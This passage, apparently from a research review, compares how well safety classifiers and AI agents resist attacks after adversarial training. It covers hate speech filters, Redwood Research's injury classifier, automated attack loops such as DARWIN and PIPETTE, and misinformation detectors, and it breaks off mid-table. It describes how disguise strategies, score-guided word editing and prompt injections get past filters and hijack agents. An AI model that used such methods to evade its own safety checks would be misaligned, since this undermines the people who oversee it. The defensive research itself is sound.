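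| Classifier | Offensive comments caught (of 1,000) | Harmless comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 815 | 141 |
| Plus 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | 820 | 178 |
| Plus 3,000 successful attacks | 861 | 346 |

After training on the attacks, the classifier caught 46 more offensive comments but wrongly flagged 205 more harmless ones. Some of this change may come from a lower threshold, because the researchers adjusted each classifier's threshold to suit test data like its own training data. The three classifiers therefore had different false-positive rates. Martins da Cruz and Cormack created a similar problem by training a spam filter on new spam and old legitimate mail.

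The hate speech study dealt with this better. In each round after the first, half of the entries were versions of other entries, changed just enough to reverse the correct label. An annotator might replace a minority group with "the local council", for example, which turns hate speech into an ordinary complaint. A classifier that has learned to react to angry phrasing alone will get one of the two wrong.

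Vidgen and colleagues also tested their classifiers on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short entries that test for 29 specific weaknesses. Overall accuracy rose from 60 percent for the first classifier to 95 percent for the last, but accuracy on harmless entries fell at first. After one round of training on attacks, the classifier recognised 91 percent of the hateful entries but only 67 percent of the harmless ones. By the end, the figures were 95 and 93 percent. Only the later rounds included paired entries, which may explain much of the recovery, though the researchers did not test their effect separately.

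The 95 percent probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. In the second round, the annotators worked from a list of weaknesses known from earlier research, and HateCheck tests for similar ones. The study also had no comparison group, so training on 41,000 expert entries written without a classifier to attack might have worked nearly as well.

### Do attacks teach more than ordinary examples?

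Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a randomised study of a single round of attack. The models' task was to find the answer to a question in a short passage from Wikipedia. Workers were randomly assigned to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or questions with no model present. Everyone received the same base pay, and those attacking a model earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each source, about 11,000 in the comparison with BERT.

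Training on adversarial data usually helped models answer questions that other researchers had collected by attacking models. One model gave exactly the right answer to 21.9 percent of a difficult set after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and to 12.8 percent after training on ordinary questions. For ordinary questions from other sources, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. Across 12 outside datasets, BERT did significantly better on nine after training on the ordinary questions, and by more than 10 percentage points on six of those. DROP, one of the other three, was also collected by attacking a model.

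The attackers had changed the mix of questions. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus learned to ask about other things. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore had fewer "when" questions to learn from.

Training on a random selection of the attackers' questions, including those the model had answered correctly, usually gave better results than training only on the questions that fooled it. Retraining a model only on examples it got wrong may therefore leave out useful ones. Adding the adversarial questions to the original training data, instead of using them alone, also narrowed the gap on several datasets.

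In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds because they suspected that one was too few. Their model read a paragraph and judged whether a given sentence followed from it. They used only ten paragraphs to make rapid progress affordable. In each round, they collected 550 sentences from each of three groups of workers. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

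Experts then wrote about 1,000 test sentences on the same ten paragraphs, without aiming them at any model. Training on ordinary sentences gave the best results for the first four rounds. After that, adding more of them brought little improvement, and training on adversarial sentences worked better. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated target was right 84.4 percent of the time, compared with 93.2 percent for people. It made 26 percent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences and had fewer usable training examples (6,911 against 7,684), though each cost about twice as much.

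This may partly explain the conflict with the question-answering study, which stopped after one round. Another likely reason is that attacks on an updated model are more varied. Workers can keep exploiting the same weakness if the target never changes, but retraining it forces them to find something new. Wallace and colleagues measured how closely each sentence resembled its nearest match in the same collection. Sentences written against the fixed model were slightly more alike than ordinary ones (41.9 against 41.2 on their scale), while those written against the updated model were less alike (39.5).

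The distance between training and test data matters at least as much. The experts were new authors, but they wrote about paragraphs for which the training data already included hundreds of examples. On two established tests with other material, the models from all three groups and the model they had started from all performed about equally well. Twenty rounds of attack had improved the model's performance on ten paragraphs, with no measurable gain elsewhere. Even the 21.9 percent in the question-answering study came from a test that resembled the training data in one respect, since people had written both to fool a model.

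Repeated attacks would be more likely to strengthen a spam filter if legitimate mail varied little and attackers kept to related tricks. A safety classifier for a general-purpose AI model has to handle almost any subject, so it seems closer to the case in which the gains disappeared.

### Counting the minutes until a failure

All these tests measure how often a classifier fails on a set of examples. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) also measured how long people needed to make it fail. The researchers, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, chose a harmless task to stand in for settings where one failure could be catastrophic. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed the next one. A classifier had to block any continuation that introduced a new injury at least as bad as a cut or bruise to a person or animal,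 or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death also counted as injuries.

The filter blocked any sentence that scored above roughly 0.002, meaning the classifier estimated more than about a 0.2 percent chance of injury. This threshold blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, which is too many for an email provider, but a story generator can try again, up to 100 times in this case. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which human judges still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

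The researchers trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples from fan fiction and then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, with the classifier's score on screen. A language model paraphrased the successful ones, which gave 12,514 more. Contractors then produced another 4,904 with an editing tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. Each time the researchers added attacks to the training set, they removed the same number of ordinary examples, so its size stayed constant.

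To time the attacks, the researchers assigned each contractor to a randomly chosen classifier each day without revealing which one it was. Other contractors checked that each successful attack described an injury. The researchers then divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of successes. They also measured the times without the tool in a smaller experiment.

| Classifier | Injuries missed in ordinary stories (of 2,447) | Minutes per successful attack, with tool | Minutes per successful attack, without tool |
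|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on attacks | 2 | 13 | 20 |
| After training on all three kinds | 2 | 26 | 44 |

The two classifiers performed equally well on ordinary stories, but two misses are too few to compare them precisely. By a standard calculation, a classifier that misses 2 injuries in 2,447 could have a true miss rate from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340. Distinguishing two very reliable classifiers this way could take millions of labelled sentences, because only about 2.4 percent of the test sentences contained an injury.

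An ordinary test also samples what the story generator tends to write, whereas an attacker looks for the sentences most likely to get through. The average time that takes depends on two things:

minutes per success = minutes per attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

If a contractor tries one rewording a minute, an average of 13 minutes means about 1 rewording in 13 works, and 26 minutes means about 1 in 26. Such rewordings are very rare in ordinary stories, so a classifier can become twice as resistant to them with no change in its ordinary error rate. The average time also measures resistance in hours of paid work, and it remains informative when ordinary failures are too rare to count.

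A doubling is still a modest gain against a persistent attacker. If the chance of success is the same every minute, someone with the tool has about a 99 percent chance of beating the first classifier within an hour and about a 90 percent chance of beating the final one. Ten people attacking the final classifier would together find about 23 failures an hour.

Retraining does not seem to have opened many new weaknesses. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining failures had probably been there from the start. The final classifier also resisted many of the attacks aimed at its predecessors. However, the contractors in the timed test used the same two methods that had supplied much of the training data, writing by hand and editing with the tool. The doubling is therefore evidence only about new examples of familiar kinds of attack.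 The study did not hold out a method from training to test whether the gain would carry over to unfamiliar kinds.

### When the attackers or the setting change

The number of minutes also depends on who is attacking and what counts as a success. The contractors' later attacks mostly hinted at injuries. In a sample of ten attacks on the first classifier, the most serious revealed that a character had lost a hand. In a sample of ten on the final classifier, the most serious only implied that a character's father was dead. Some of these were borderline, partly because a misunderstanding with a supplier meant that people couldn't choose "unsure" as a label. One of the researchers then used the tool for about an hour and got the final classifier to pass a sentence that began "His heart exploded, and he died instantly".

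The researcher took an hour rather than 26 minutes, but found a far worse failure. A developer who cares about catastrophic failures would need to measure separately how long those take to find, using attackers who search in different ways. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the researcher's success partly to searching differently. They expected larger classifiers to make fewer mistakes but doubted that size alone would remove the problem.

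The second-round classifier in the hate speech study had a similar limit. It did well on new entries by annotators whose earlier work it had trained on, but much worse on entries by annotators whose work the researchers had kept out of training. It had learned something about how particular people wrote, so the researchers made sure that about half of each test set came from annotators whose work it had not been trained on.

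After three rounds, Dinan and colleagues changed the task by showing workers part of a conversation and asking them to continue it with a reply that was offensive in context. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless alone but cruel as an answer to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. The workers' average score, which had fallen to 1.6 points, rose to 2.89. The classifier judged each reply without seeing the conversation, so more examples could not have taught it to recognise this kind of attack. The researchers had to give it the earlier messages as well, which raised the F1 score of their best design from 59 to 66 percent.

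## Do more automated attacks make a stronger defence?

Human attackers are slow. Redwood Research's contractors took an average of 26 minutes to beat the final injury classifier once, even with a tool to help them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* uses a group of language models to get about 4,000 labelled examples, half of them harmful, in about five hours. Several research teams have built loops in which one program attacks a defence and another retrains the defence on the results. Such a loop can produce far more attacks than people can, but the attacking program may repeat a few tricks, and the defence may learn to stop only that program.

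### A loop that labels its own attacks

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a loop around a safety classifier that marks prompts safe or unsafe. The attacking program keeps a pool of strategies, each a reusable way of disguising a request. It starts with 50 and builds up to 200 by collecting published strategies, combining and altering existing ones, and revising some that failed. A new strategy enters the pool only if it differs enough from the others and works at least 80 percent of the time against a small test model.

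In each round, the program takes requests with known labels, disguises them and shows them to the current classifier. When the classifier gets one wrong, the program saves that version for training. Otherwise the program tries again, up to 20 times, and saves its last attempt. The next classifier starts from the current one and trains on the saved examples.

Nobody has to label the disguised requests, because each one keeps the label of the original. Another model discards any rewrite that changes what is being requested. An email provider can't avoid labelling this way, because it doesn't know what a stranger has hidden in a message.

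Each of the 20 rounds uses 50 harmful and 450 harmless requests for training, with half of each group disguised. The disguised harmless requests teach the classifier that a disguise is not proof of bad intent. The paired entries in the hate speech study served the same purpose.

### What the loop added

To test whether the loop itself helped, Qi and colleagues trained other versions of the classifier with the same number of examples and the same limit on attack attempts. The table shows the average share of unsafe prompts that each version caught on nine benchmarks. The first row is the starting classifier.

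| Training | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting classifier | 84.7% |
| A fixed set of attacks, made with all 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, from a fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, from a pool that grows without feedback from the classifier | 91.7% |
| New attacks each round, from a fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
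| The full loop | 95.0% |

The full loop beat the fixed set by 5.4 percentage points without using more data. About 2.9 points came from making new attacks against the current classifier, and the other 2.5 came from letting the strategies develop alongside the classifier.

These figures cover only recall, but the final classifier also did well on false positives. It passed nearly all the prompts in six standard sets of harmless questions, though these mostly test science, arithmetic and common sense and look nothing like attacks. On two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it passed 97.6 percent of one but only 80.0 percent of the other. Both rates were the highest of any classifier in the comparison.

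The researchers also ran a time-shift experiment, using copies of the attacker and the classifier saved at seven stages. The attacker with 150 strategies beat the classifier from the 50-strategy stage on 84 percent of target requests, with up to 60 attempts at each. Later classifiers resisted earlier attackers better, so both sides had improved rather than just cycling through the same few tricks.

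To test the classifiers on new attacks, Qi and colleagues kept whole attack families out of training and used 30 strategies from those families to disguise 100 harmful requests. The classifier from the 50-strategy stage let through 54 percent of the prompts, and the one from the 200-strategy stage let through 26 percent. A classifier trained throughout against the original 50 strategies still let through 49 percent, so most of the improvement depended on developing the attacker further. This is much better evidence of strength against new attacks than Wallace and colleagues found, because their 20 rounds of human attack brought no measurable gain outside the ten paragraphs they used.

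But the researchers wrote the test prompts once and did not adapt them to the classifier. An attacker who could try several strategies would succeed more often, and new attacks still got past the improved classifiers.

### Does the defence forget?

A neural network that trains on new attacks can stop recognising old ones, because the new training changes the weights it used to detect them. This is called forgetting, and it lets an attacker succeed by reusing an old attack.

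The guardrail in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* is a useful case because its six rounds responded to threats in real traffic. Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, ran it for customers from April to June 2026. Each round began with a threat that the current version was missing. Three of the threats were ways of disguising a request, and three were kinds of harmful content that the guardrail had not learned to recognise, such as gambling advice. The developers tested every version on all six threats, mostly with samples from customers' traffic. These are the F1 scores, as percentages:

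| Threat, in order of training | First version | Just before its own round | Just after its own round | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (disguise) | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| 2 (content) | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3 (content) | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 4 (content) | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| 5 (disguise) | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| 6 (disguise) | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

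The last two columns are almost identical, so the guardrail forgot very little. By the end, its scores had also risen slightly on five of six general safety benchmarks and fallen by 0.2 points on the sixth.

One likely reason is that each round's training data includes the examples kept from all earlier rounds. The developers also release a new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise, they train it further or give it a new batch of examples.

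It is less clear whether starting again from the base model helped. The main experiments have no comparison group that continued from the previous version, and the paper is inconsistent about the starting point. Its overview describes training from the previous version, but its training section describes training from the base model. DARWIN's classifier continues from the previous round, and it still got better at resisting earlier attackers. DARWIN's attacking program keeps old strategies, so they can reappear in any later round. Keeping old attacks in the training therefore seems to matter more than restarting.

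The guardrail was much better at retaining defences against earlier threats than at generalising to new ones. Its score on the sixth threat rose from 58 to 69 over five rounds aimed at other threats, then to 97 after a round aimed at the sixth. DARWIN's better results on unseen families may come from training on up to 200 strategies instead of one threat at a time, but this is a guess because the two studies used different tests.

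In an experiment with the gambling threat, the developers tested which examples to keep. When they trained only on examples that the old version got wrong or was unsure about, the new version caught 90 percent of harmful messages and blocked 8.8 percent of harmless ones. When they added some easy examples, it caught 99 percent and blocked 1.5 percent. Kaushik and colleagues also found, in a study of question answering, that training only on a model's failures leaves out useful examples.

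The loop still needs people. Sangfor's staff spend about two hours per threat confirming that it is real and collecting at least 30 examples, and the rest takes 14 to 22 hours of automated work. The same job used to take 40 to 90 hours by hand. Over two months the loop dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate examples write poorly in such languages.

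*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that learns while an AI agent works through a series of tasks. After each task, the system updates its written rules, memories and permissions. After 512 tasks, it also retrains a separate classifier that judges individual steps as safe or unsafe. To limit forgetting, the training penalises the classifier for moving too far from its original behaviour.

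Over 1,024 tasks, 28.4 percent ended in an unsafe outcome when neither part changed, 18.0 percent when only the written material changed, and 14.0 percent when both did. The system completed 44, 75 and 76 percent of tasks respectively, so it didn't become safer by refusing to work. Retraining the classifier could affect only the second half of the series. If results in the first half were the same with and without retraining, it cut unsafe outcomes in the second half from about 17 to about 9 percent.

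This is a large gain, but the system was working on fairly familiar tasks. The security tasks, which made up 620 of the 1,024, came from the same six scenarios throughout. The system also received official feedback after every task, which a company would rarely get from real attackers.

### More attacks, weaker defence

Developers commonly train AI agents on large collections of successful prompt injections, and in 2025 OpenAI described using automated attacks to harden the agent in its Atlas browser. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to test whether the tool that breaks the agent most often provides the best training.

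Both tools attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent of the tasks and collected 4,282 working attacks. PISmith succeeded on 69 percent and collected 7,132. The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection and tested them with three attack methods not used in training.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and used two kinds of training. Reward training rewards the agent when it finishes the user's task without obeying the injected instruction. Imitation training teaches it to repeat what it did when there was no attack. The table shows the number of test tasks, out of 40, that the most successful of the three attack methods hijacked. The last column shows the results for PIPETTE, the researchers' own attack tool.

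| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected from Qwen | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen hijacked, reward training | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen hijacked, imitation training | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Attacks collected from Llama | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama hijacked, reward training | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama hijacked, imitation training | 6 | 8 | 2 |

After reward training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks, attackers could hijack Qwen in 47.5 percent of the test tasks, compared with 27.5 percent after training on RL-Hammer's. Training on PISmith's collection also produced the weaker defence in both Llama comparisons.

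But the sample is small. The first gap is eight tasks, the two Llama gaps are one and two, and the remaining comparison went the other way by one. Even with two equally good defences, a gap as large as eight would occur about one time in ten, by a standard test that treats the results as independent. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen model, so the 47.5 percent is not a rate to expect in ordinary use.

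The results show that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence. However, PIPETTE's collection was the largest and gave the best results in every row, so the results don't show that a large collection does harm.

### Counting families instead of attacks

He and colleagues think the difference is partly due to coverage, the range of attack strategies in the training data. Rewarding a tool for each success tends to make it find one strategy that works and reuse it. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy them with changes such as adding irrelevant text.

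Suppose there are ten attack families, and a filter learns to block a whole family after training on a few hundred examples from it. One tool finds 7,000 successful attacks from two families, while another finds 4,000 spread evenly over eight.

| | Repetitive tool | Varied tool |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks found | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| Families the filter learns to block | 2 | 8 |
| Chance that an attack from a random family gets through | 80% | 20% |
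| Average number of families an attacker must try before one works | 1.2 | 3.7 |

Adding another 7,000 attacks from the same two families would not change the first column. But a persistent attacker beats both filters, because the attacker needs only one family that the filter doesn't cover, as in the game with three disguises. Covering more families mainly makes the attacker search longer, until the filter covers all ten and the attacker has to invent an eleventh.

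The count also simplifies by treating every family as equally likely. If criminals used only the two families that the repetitive tool found, its filter would stop every attack they sent, and a varied tool that missed one of those two would do worse. A developer who knows which families are in common use should give those families more weight in the count.

PIPETTE tries to reward coverage directly. A language model describes how each successful attack works, apart from its wording, and the program condenses these descriptions into a list of basic strategies. It then scores each new attack from 0 to 1 according to how well the list explains it. The extra reward for variety is

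reward = success × (1 − explanation score)

where success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. A successful attack with an explanation score of 0.9 earns 0.1, while one that scores 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, so the tool can't profit from writing nonsense.

The program regularly updates its list and keeps the old strategies on it. Without updates, the tool could find one new strategy and repeat it indefinitely. If the list held only recent strategies, the tool could return to old ones and earn the reward again.

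The researchers used the same score to check how well each tool's collection explained attacks from an outside set. In the Qwen test, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2, PISmith's stopped improving early in the run, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. This supports the explanation, but a language model assigned the scores, and nobody has checked them against human judgment. The collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled attacks, and He and colleagues don't claim that coverage was the only cause.

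DARWIN offers a cleaner comparison, because the number of training examples was the same. Increasing its fixed pool from 100 to 200 strategies raised recall from 90.3 to 92.5 percent. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against agents, cites another study in which training on extra attacks from just two templates raised the success rate of an unseen attack family from 25.7 to 30.7 percent.

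### Training against a single opponent

In July 2026, OpenAI reported results from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it trains by self-play, in which the attacker and the defending model learn from each other. It reported six times fewer failures on its hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection (where the attacker writes to the model instead of hiding instructions in something the model reads), and a failure rate of 0.05 percent against GPT-Red itself.

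OpenAI measured the 0.05 percent with the same attacker its model had been trained to resist. The result shows that the training worked against that attacker but, as in Montasser and colleagues' theory, doesn't guarantee that it will work against a different one.

A model trained against one attacker can still be very vulnerable to another. In the DARWIN study, Qi and colleagues used their attacker on four language models that other teams had trained in loops with attackers of their own. It got harmful answers for 92 to 100 percent of target requests, and the average number of attempts ranged from about 3 to 21. GPT-Red may well be a stronger attacker to train against than those were, but only tests with outside attackers can establish how well that training protects against other attacks.

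GPT-Red's target is also an agent rather than a filter. An agent can ignore a planted instruction and continue with the user's task, while a filter must pass or block what it receives. OpenAI's figures are therefore weak evidence of how many attacks a filter could stop without blocking too much legitimate material.

### Testing a defence that has trained on attacks

Static tests take little compute and are easy to repeat, which makes them useful for detecting forgetting, but they are poor at ranking defences that have already been trained on attacks. For example, He and colleagues compared two agents built on the same underlying model, one trained with their full method, PIPETTE, and the other with an earlier method, SecOPD. Five static attacks succeeded on an average of 0.48 percent of target tasks against the PIPETTE agent and 0.52 percent against the SecOPD agent, which is nearly the same.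 When a search program could rewrite its attack up to 248 times per task, it hijacked the PIPETTE agent on 2 of 40 tasks and the SecOPD agent on 12. These tasks were harder than those in the static test, which accounts for some of the increase, but both agents faced the same ones.

Results on held-out attack families depend on how researchers divide attacks into families. Qi and colleagues grouped attacks by how they worked and removed near-duplicates, which is stricter than removing attacks with similar wording. But *AutoPI* points out that studies of attack variety each use their own set of strategies, so their coverage scores are hard to compare.

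An attack can be adaptive because the attacker knows how the defence works, or because the attacker learns from repeated attempts against it. The search programs in the PIPETTE study were adaptive only in the second sense. They used a small model to write the attacks and received no instructions about PIPETTE's design, so a stronger attacker who studied the design could probably do better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al.) gives good reason to expect this, because most of the 12 published defences it tested failed against adaptive attacks.

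One general-purpose adaptive attacker may not be enough either. *AutoPI* reports a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood such an attacker in 60 percent of scenarios, when the attacker had 150 attempts at each. When the attacker was restricted to a single technique, the model withstood it in only 36 percent. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't explore it thoroughly. A good test therefore also includes attackers that each concentrate on one technique.

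All of these tests need a fixed false-positive rate. When Qi and colleagues removed the harmless examples from DARWIN's training, the classifier caught more unsafe prompts. But the share of harmless prompts it let through fell from 98.8 to 58.2 percent on a set of everyday questions, and from 80 to 25 percent on the harder set of prompts that resemble harmful ones.

For an agent, the equivalent is the share of ordinary tasks it still completes. After imitation training on the RL-Hammer collection, attackers could hijack the Llama agent in 6 of the 40 test tasks, but it completed only 15 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 39 before training. After the same training on the PISmith collection, attackers could hijack it in 8 test tasks, and it completed 16 ordinary tasks. With PIPETTE's full method, it completed 40 ordinary tasks, and the strongest search program hijacked it in only one of the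 40 test tasks.

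## Does the method carry over to misinformation?

DARWIN's loop could label its own attacks, but a social media platform has to establish that a story is false before it can learn from it, and often it can't do that from the text alone. Someone writing a false story can also change far more of what the classifier sees than a spammer can.

### What a classifier can examine

News classifiers usually rely on writing style, the truth of the claims, or the context in social and traditional media, according to *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023). Context includes the source, how a story spreads and the accounts that spread it. The table is partly an inference from the record of email filters.

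| What the classifier examines | What an attacker can change cheaply | What retraining can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Nearly everything, including tone and style | Marks that many rewrites share, until attackers drop them |
| The claim, checked against evidence | How the claim is put, and details that no source covers | Better matching of reworded claims to evidence, but not missing evidence |
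| The source | Its name and web address, but not a long record | Recognition of known bad sources, but little about new ones |
| The pattern of sharing | A few replies and shares, but not wide genuine interest | Recognition of new kinds of coordination, once they have appeared |
| The accounts | Names and profiles, but not years of ordinary use | Signs that one operator created many accounts |

A classifier that uses only an article's wording does not check whether the article is true. It learns how unreliable outlets tend to write, so it may flag an accurate article written in an angry style and pass a false one written in the style of a news agency.

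Checking claims against evidence tests more directly whether they are true. An attacker can't easily change what reputable newspapers have printed, but Przybyła and colleagues point out that fact-checking programs usually take their evidence from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, describes attacks on the social context and the evidence as well as the text.

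The pattern of sharing is harder to fake, but it doesn't exist until people have shared the story, so a platform that waits for it acts after some of the harm is done.

### The case that spam is easier

In February 2023, members of a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list argued about whether filters would work as well against AI-written text as they had against spam (reproduced in Raggett, 2023). Hugh Glaser called the contest with spammers a huge success for the defenders. David Booth agreed that filters had done well, but thought spam was the easier problem.

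His main reason was that spam usually contains a link to click or a product to buy, which a filter can look for. A false claim has no such fixed part. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can appear as a news report, a question or a worried message from a friend, and still lead customers to withdraw their money.

Booth also thought that defenders would have less of a financial advantage against disinformation, because companies like Google can outspend an ordinary spammer, but disinformation can come from well-funded organisations. A missed spam message is a minor annoyance, while a successful propaganda campaign can do grave harm, so a filter that misses one attack in a thousand may be good enough for spam but not for propaganda.

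Misinformation is also harder to label than spam. Users can often recognise spam at a glance, but fact-checkers may need days to investigate a claim, and people may dispute their verdict. The right label can change over time. In *RADAR*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) show a fake article that one of their programs wrote. The real article reported that the police did not yet know the cause of a blast. The fake version quoted an inspector who blamed a faulty gas line. If investigators had confirmed a gas leak the next day, the classifier would have learned to flag a statement that was now largely true.

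Human judges can fall for the same tricks as classifiers. In *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, Tian, Ho and Chen (2025) had a language model rewrite fake celebrity news to make it more convincing. Knowledgeable evaluators had an F1 score of 62 percent for spotting the original fakes and 21 percent for the rewritten ones. A platform that relies on quick human judgments for its labels would probably train its next classifier on many such mistakes.

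A good reply to this argument is that a misinformation campaign usually needs reach. A fraudulent email can succeed with one reader, but a false story does little harm if only a few people see it. Reaching more people takes many accounts, repeated posts and some way of getting strangers to pass the story on, all of which leave traces that rewording doesn't remove. Spammers left similar traces when they reworded their messages but kept sending them through the same networks of hijacked computers.

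The reply is strongest for organised campaigns in their early stages. Once ordinary people believe a story and share it sincerely, the pattern looks much like that of any popular news. Platforms may also lack email providers' motive to filter. Raggett suggests that a social network might be reluctant to dampen the arguments that keep its users engaged. All of this is plausible, but nobody in the exchange offered measurements to support it.

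### How easily a verdict changes

Most existing measurements concern wording. Przybyła and colleagues built a benchmark called BODEGA to compare attacks on misinformation classifiers. It covers four tasks: recognising strongly partisan news articles, propaganda techniques in single sentences, claims that the supplied evidence refutes, and rumours in Twitter threads. Eight automated methods attacked four classifiers on about 400 texts per task.

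An attack should change the classifier's verdict while leaving the text nearly the same, so BODEGA multiplies three numbers:

score = verdict changed (1 or 0) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

A successful attack that keeps 0.7 of the meaning and 0.95 of the characters scores about 0.67. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one that rewrites the text beyond recognition scores close to 0.

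BERT-ATTACK, one of the strongest methods, changed the verdict on 90 percent of the partisan articles, 83 percent of the fact-checking claims, 72 percent of the propaganda sentences and 62 percent of the rumour threads. These figures are averages across all four classifiers and count changes in either direction. Rumour threads may have been the hardest to attack because they contain posts by many people, and each post gives some clue to the rumour's credibility. This gives some support to the reply about traces, since one author can't easily reword other people's posts.

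Larger classifiers were more accurate but not reliably harder to fool. In fact-checking, the largest had an F1 score of 97 percent, compared with 94 percent for BERT. But the best attack aimed at getting false claims accepted scored higher against the largest classifier (0.52) than against BERT (0.41).

The attackers had advantages they would lack on a real platform. They could see the classifier's numerical score and try as many versions as they liked. BERT-ATTACK needed about 900 tries per partisan article on average. Platforms reveal almost nothing about their classifiers and can limit the number of attempts.

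### Retraining against one known attack

The CheckThat! 2024 evaluation lab, an academic competition, used the same benchmark to test a retrained classifier. The organisers trained it on ordinary examples, attacked it with BERT-ATTACK, and trained it again on a mixture of these examples and successful attacks (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*). They revealed it to the six competing teams a week before the deadline. The table shows the percentage of texts on which each attack changed the classifier's verdict.

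| Kind of text | BERT-ATTACK, ordinary classifier | BERT-ATTACK, retrained classifier | Winning team, ordinary classifier | Winning team, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 70 | 32 | 97 | 93 |
| Partisan articles | 96 | 67 | 100 | 99 |
| COVID-19 tweets | 74 | 68 | 91 | 99 |
| Rumour threads | 44 | 41 | 78 | 71 |
| Claims with evidence | 77 | 79 | 100 | 100 |

The retrained classifier withstood the attack it had trained on much better than the ordinary classifier did on propaganda and partisan articles, and about as well on rumours and factual claims. Retraining gave little protection against the winning team's attacks on any kind of text. The ordinary classifier was BERT and the retrained one was RoBERTa, a related model, so some of the improvement may come from the change of model.

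Some attackers needed more tries to fool the retrained classifier. The team in second place needed an average of about 4,100 tries to change the ordinary classifier's verdict on a propaganda sentence, and about 10,300 to change the retrained one's. It also needed more tries for three of the other four kinds of text, but for claims with evidence the average fell from about 1,400 to 500. The increase for propaganda could matter a good deal on a platform that limits attempts, though the limit would probably have stopped most attackers before 4,100.

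The winning team's 100 percent success rate on factual claims also overstates how well its attacks worked. Human judges examined 100 successful attacks on the retrained classifier from each team and found that only 11 percent of the winner's kept the original meaning. Many changed a date or a place, which can turn a false claim into a different claim. Another team changed the classifier's verdict on only 68 percent of the claims, but 96 percent of its sampled successes kept the meaning. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 65 percent of its attacks worked as intended, compared with about 11 percent of the winner's. By this measure, the retrained classifier was better than the table suggests, but an attacker could still beat it on most claims.

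### Several rounds of attack

There is little evidence on continuous retraining against misinformation. The CheckThat! classifier had only one extra round of training, and the more recent studies that update a classifier against a changing attacker did so in the laboratory, with fake stories written by a program.

Tian and colleagues ran two language-model programs against each other, one rewriting fake stories and the other debating whether they were true. The rewritten stories lowered the average F1 score of five existing detectors on fake news by 34 percent in English and 53 percent in Chinese. After the researchers updated their own detector once, the share of rewritten fakes it caught rose from 45 to 53 percent in English and from 17 to 22 percent in Chinese.

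These gains probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The update gave the detector a summary of the instructions that the attacking program was following, which a platform would seldom have. The test also contained only fake stories, so a detector could have improved its score just by calling more stories fake.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of attack and training. In each round, a language model acting as the attacker altered the facts in 500 real news articles, and the researchers trained a classifier on these fakes and 500 real articles. The attacker received written feedback on what had exposed its earlier fakes. For comparison, the researchers also trained classifiers on the same number of fakes from an attacker that never changed, either all at once or in five rounds.

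They then tested every classifier on fakes by GPT-5.3 Instant, a model not used in training. The scores below give the chance, in percent, that a classifier rates a random real article as more likely to be real than a random fake. Random guessing would score 50. The ranges cover three attacking models.

| Training | Reading the article alone | With related news articles as evidence |
|---|---|---|
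| All at once, fixed attacker | 58–59 | 59–66 |
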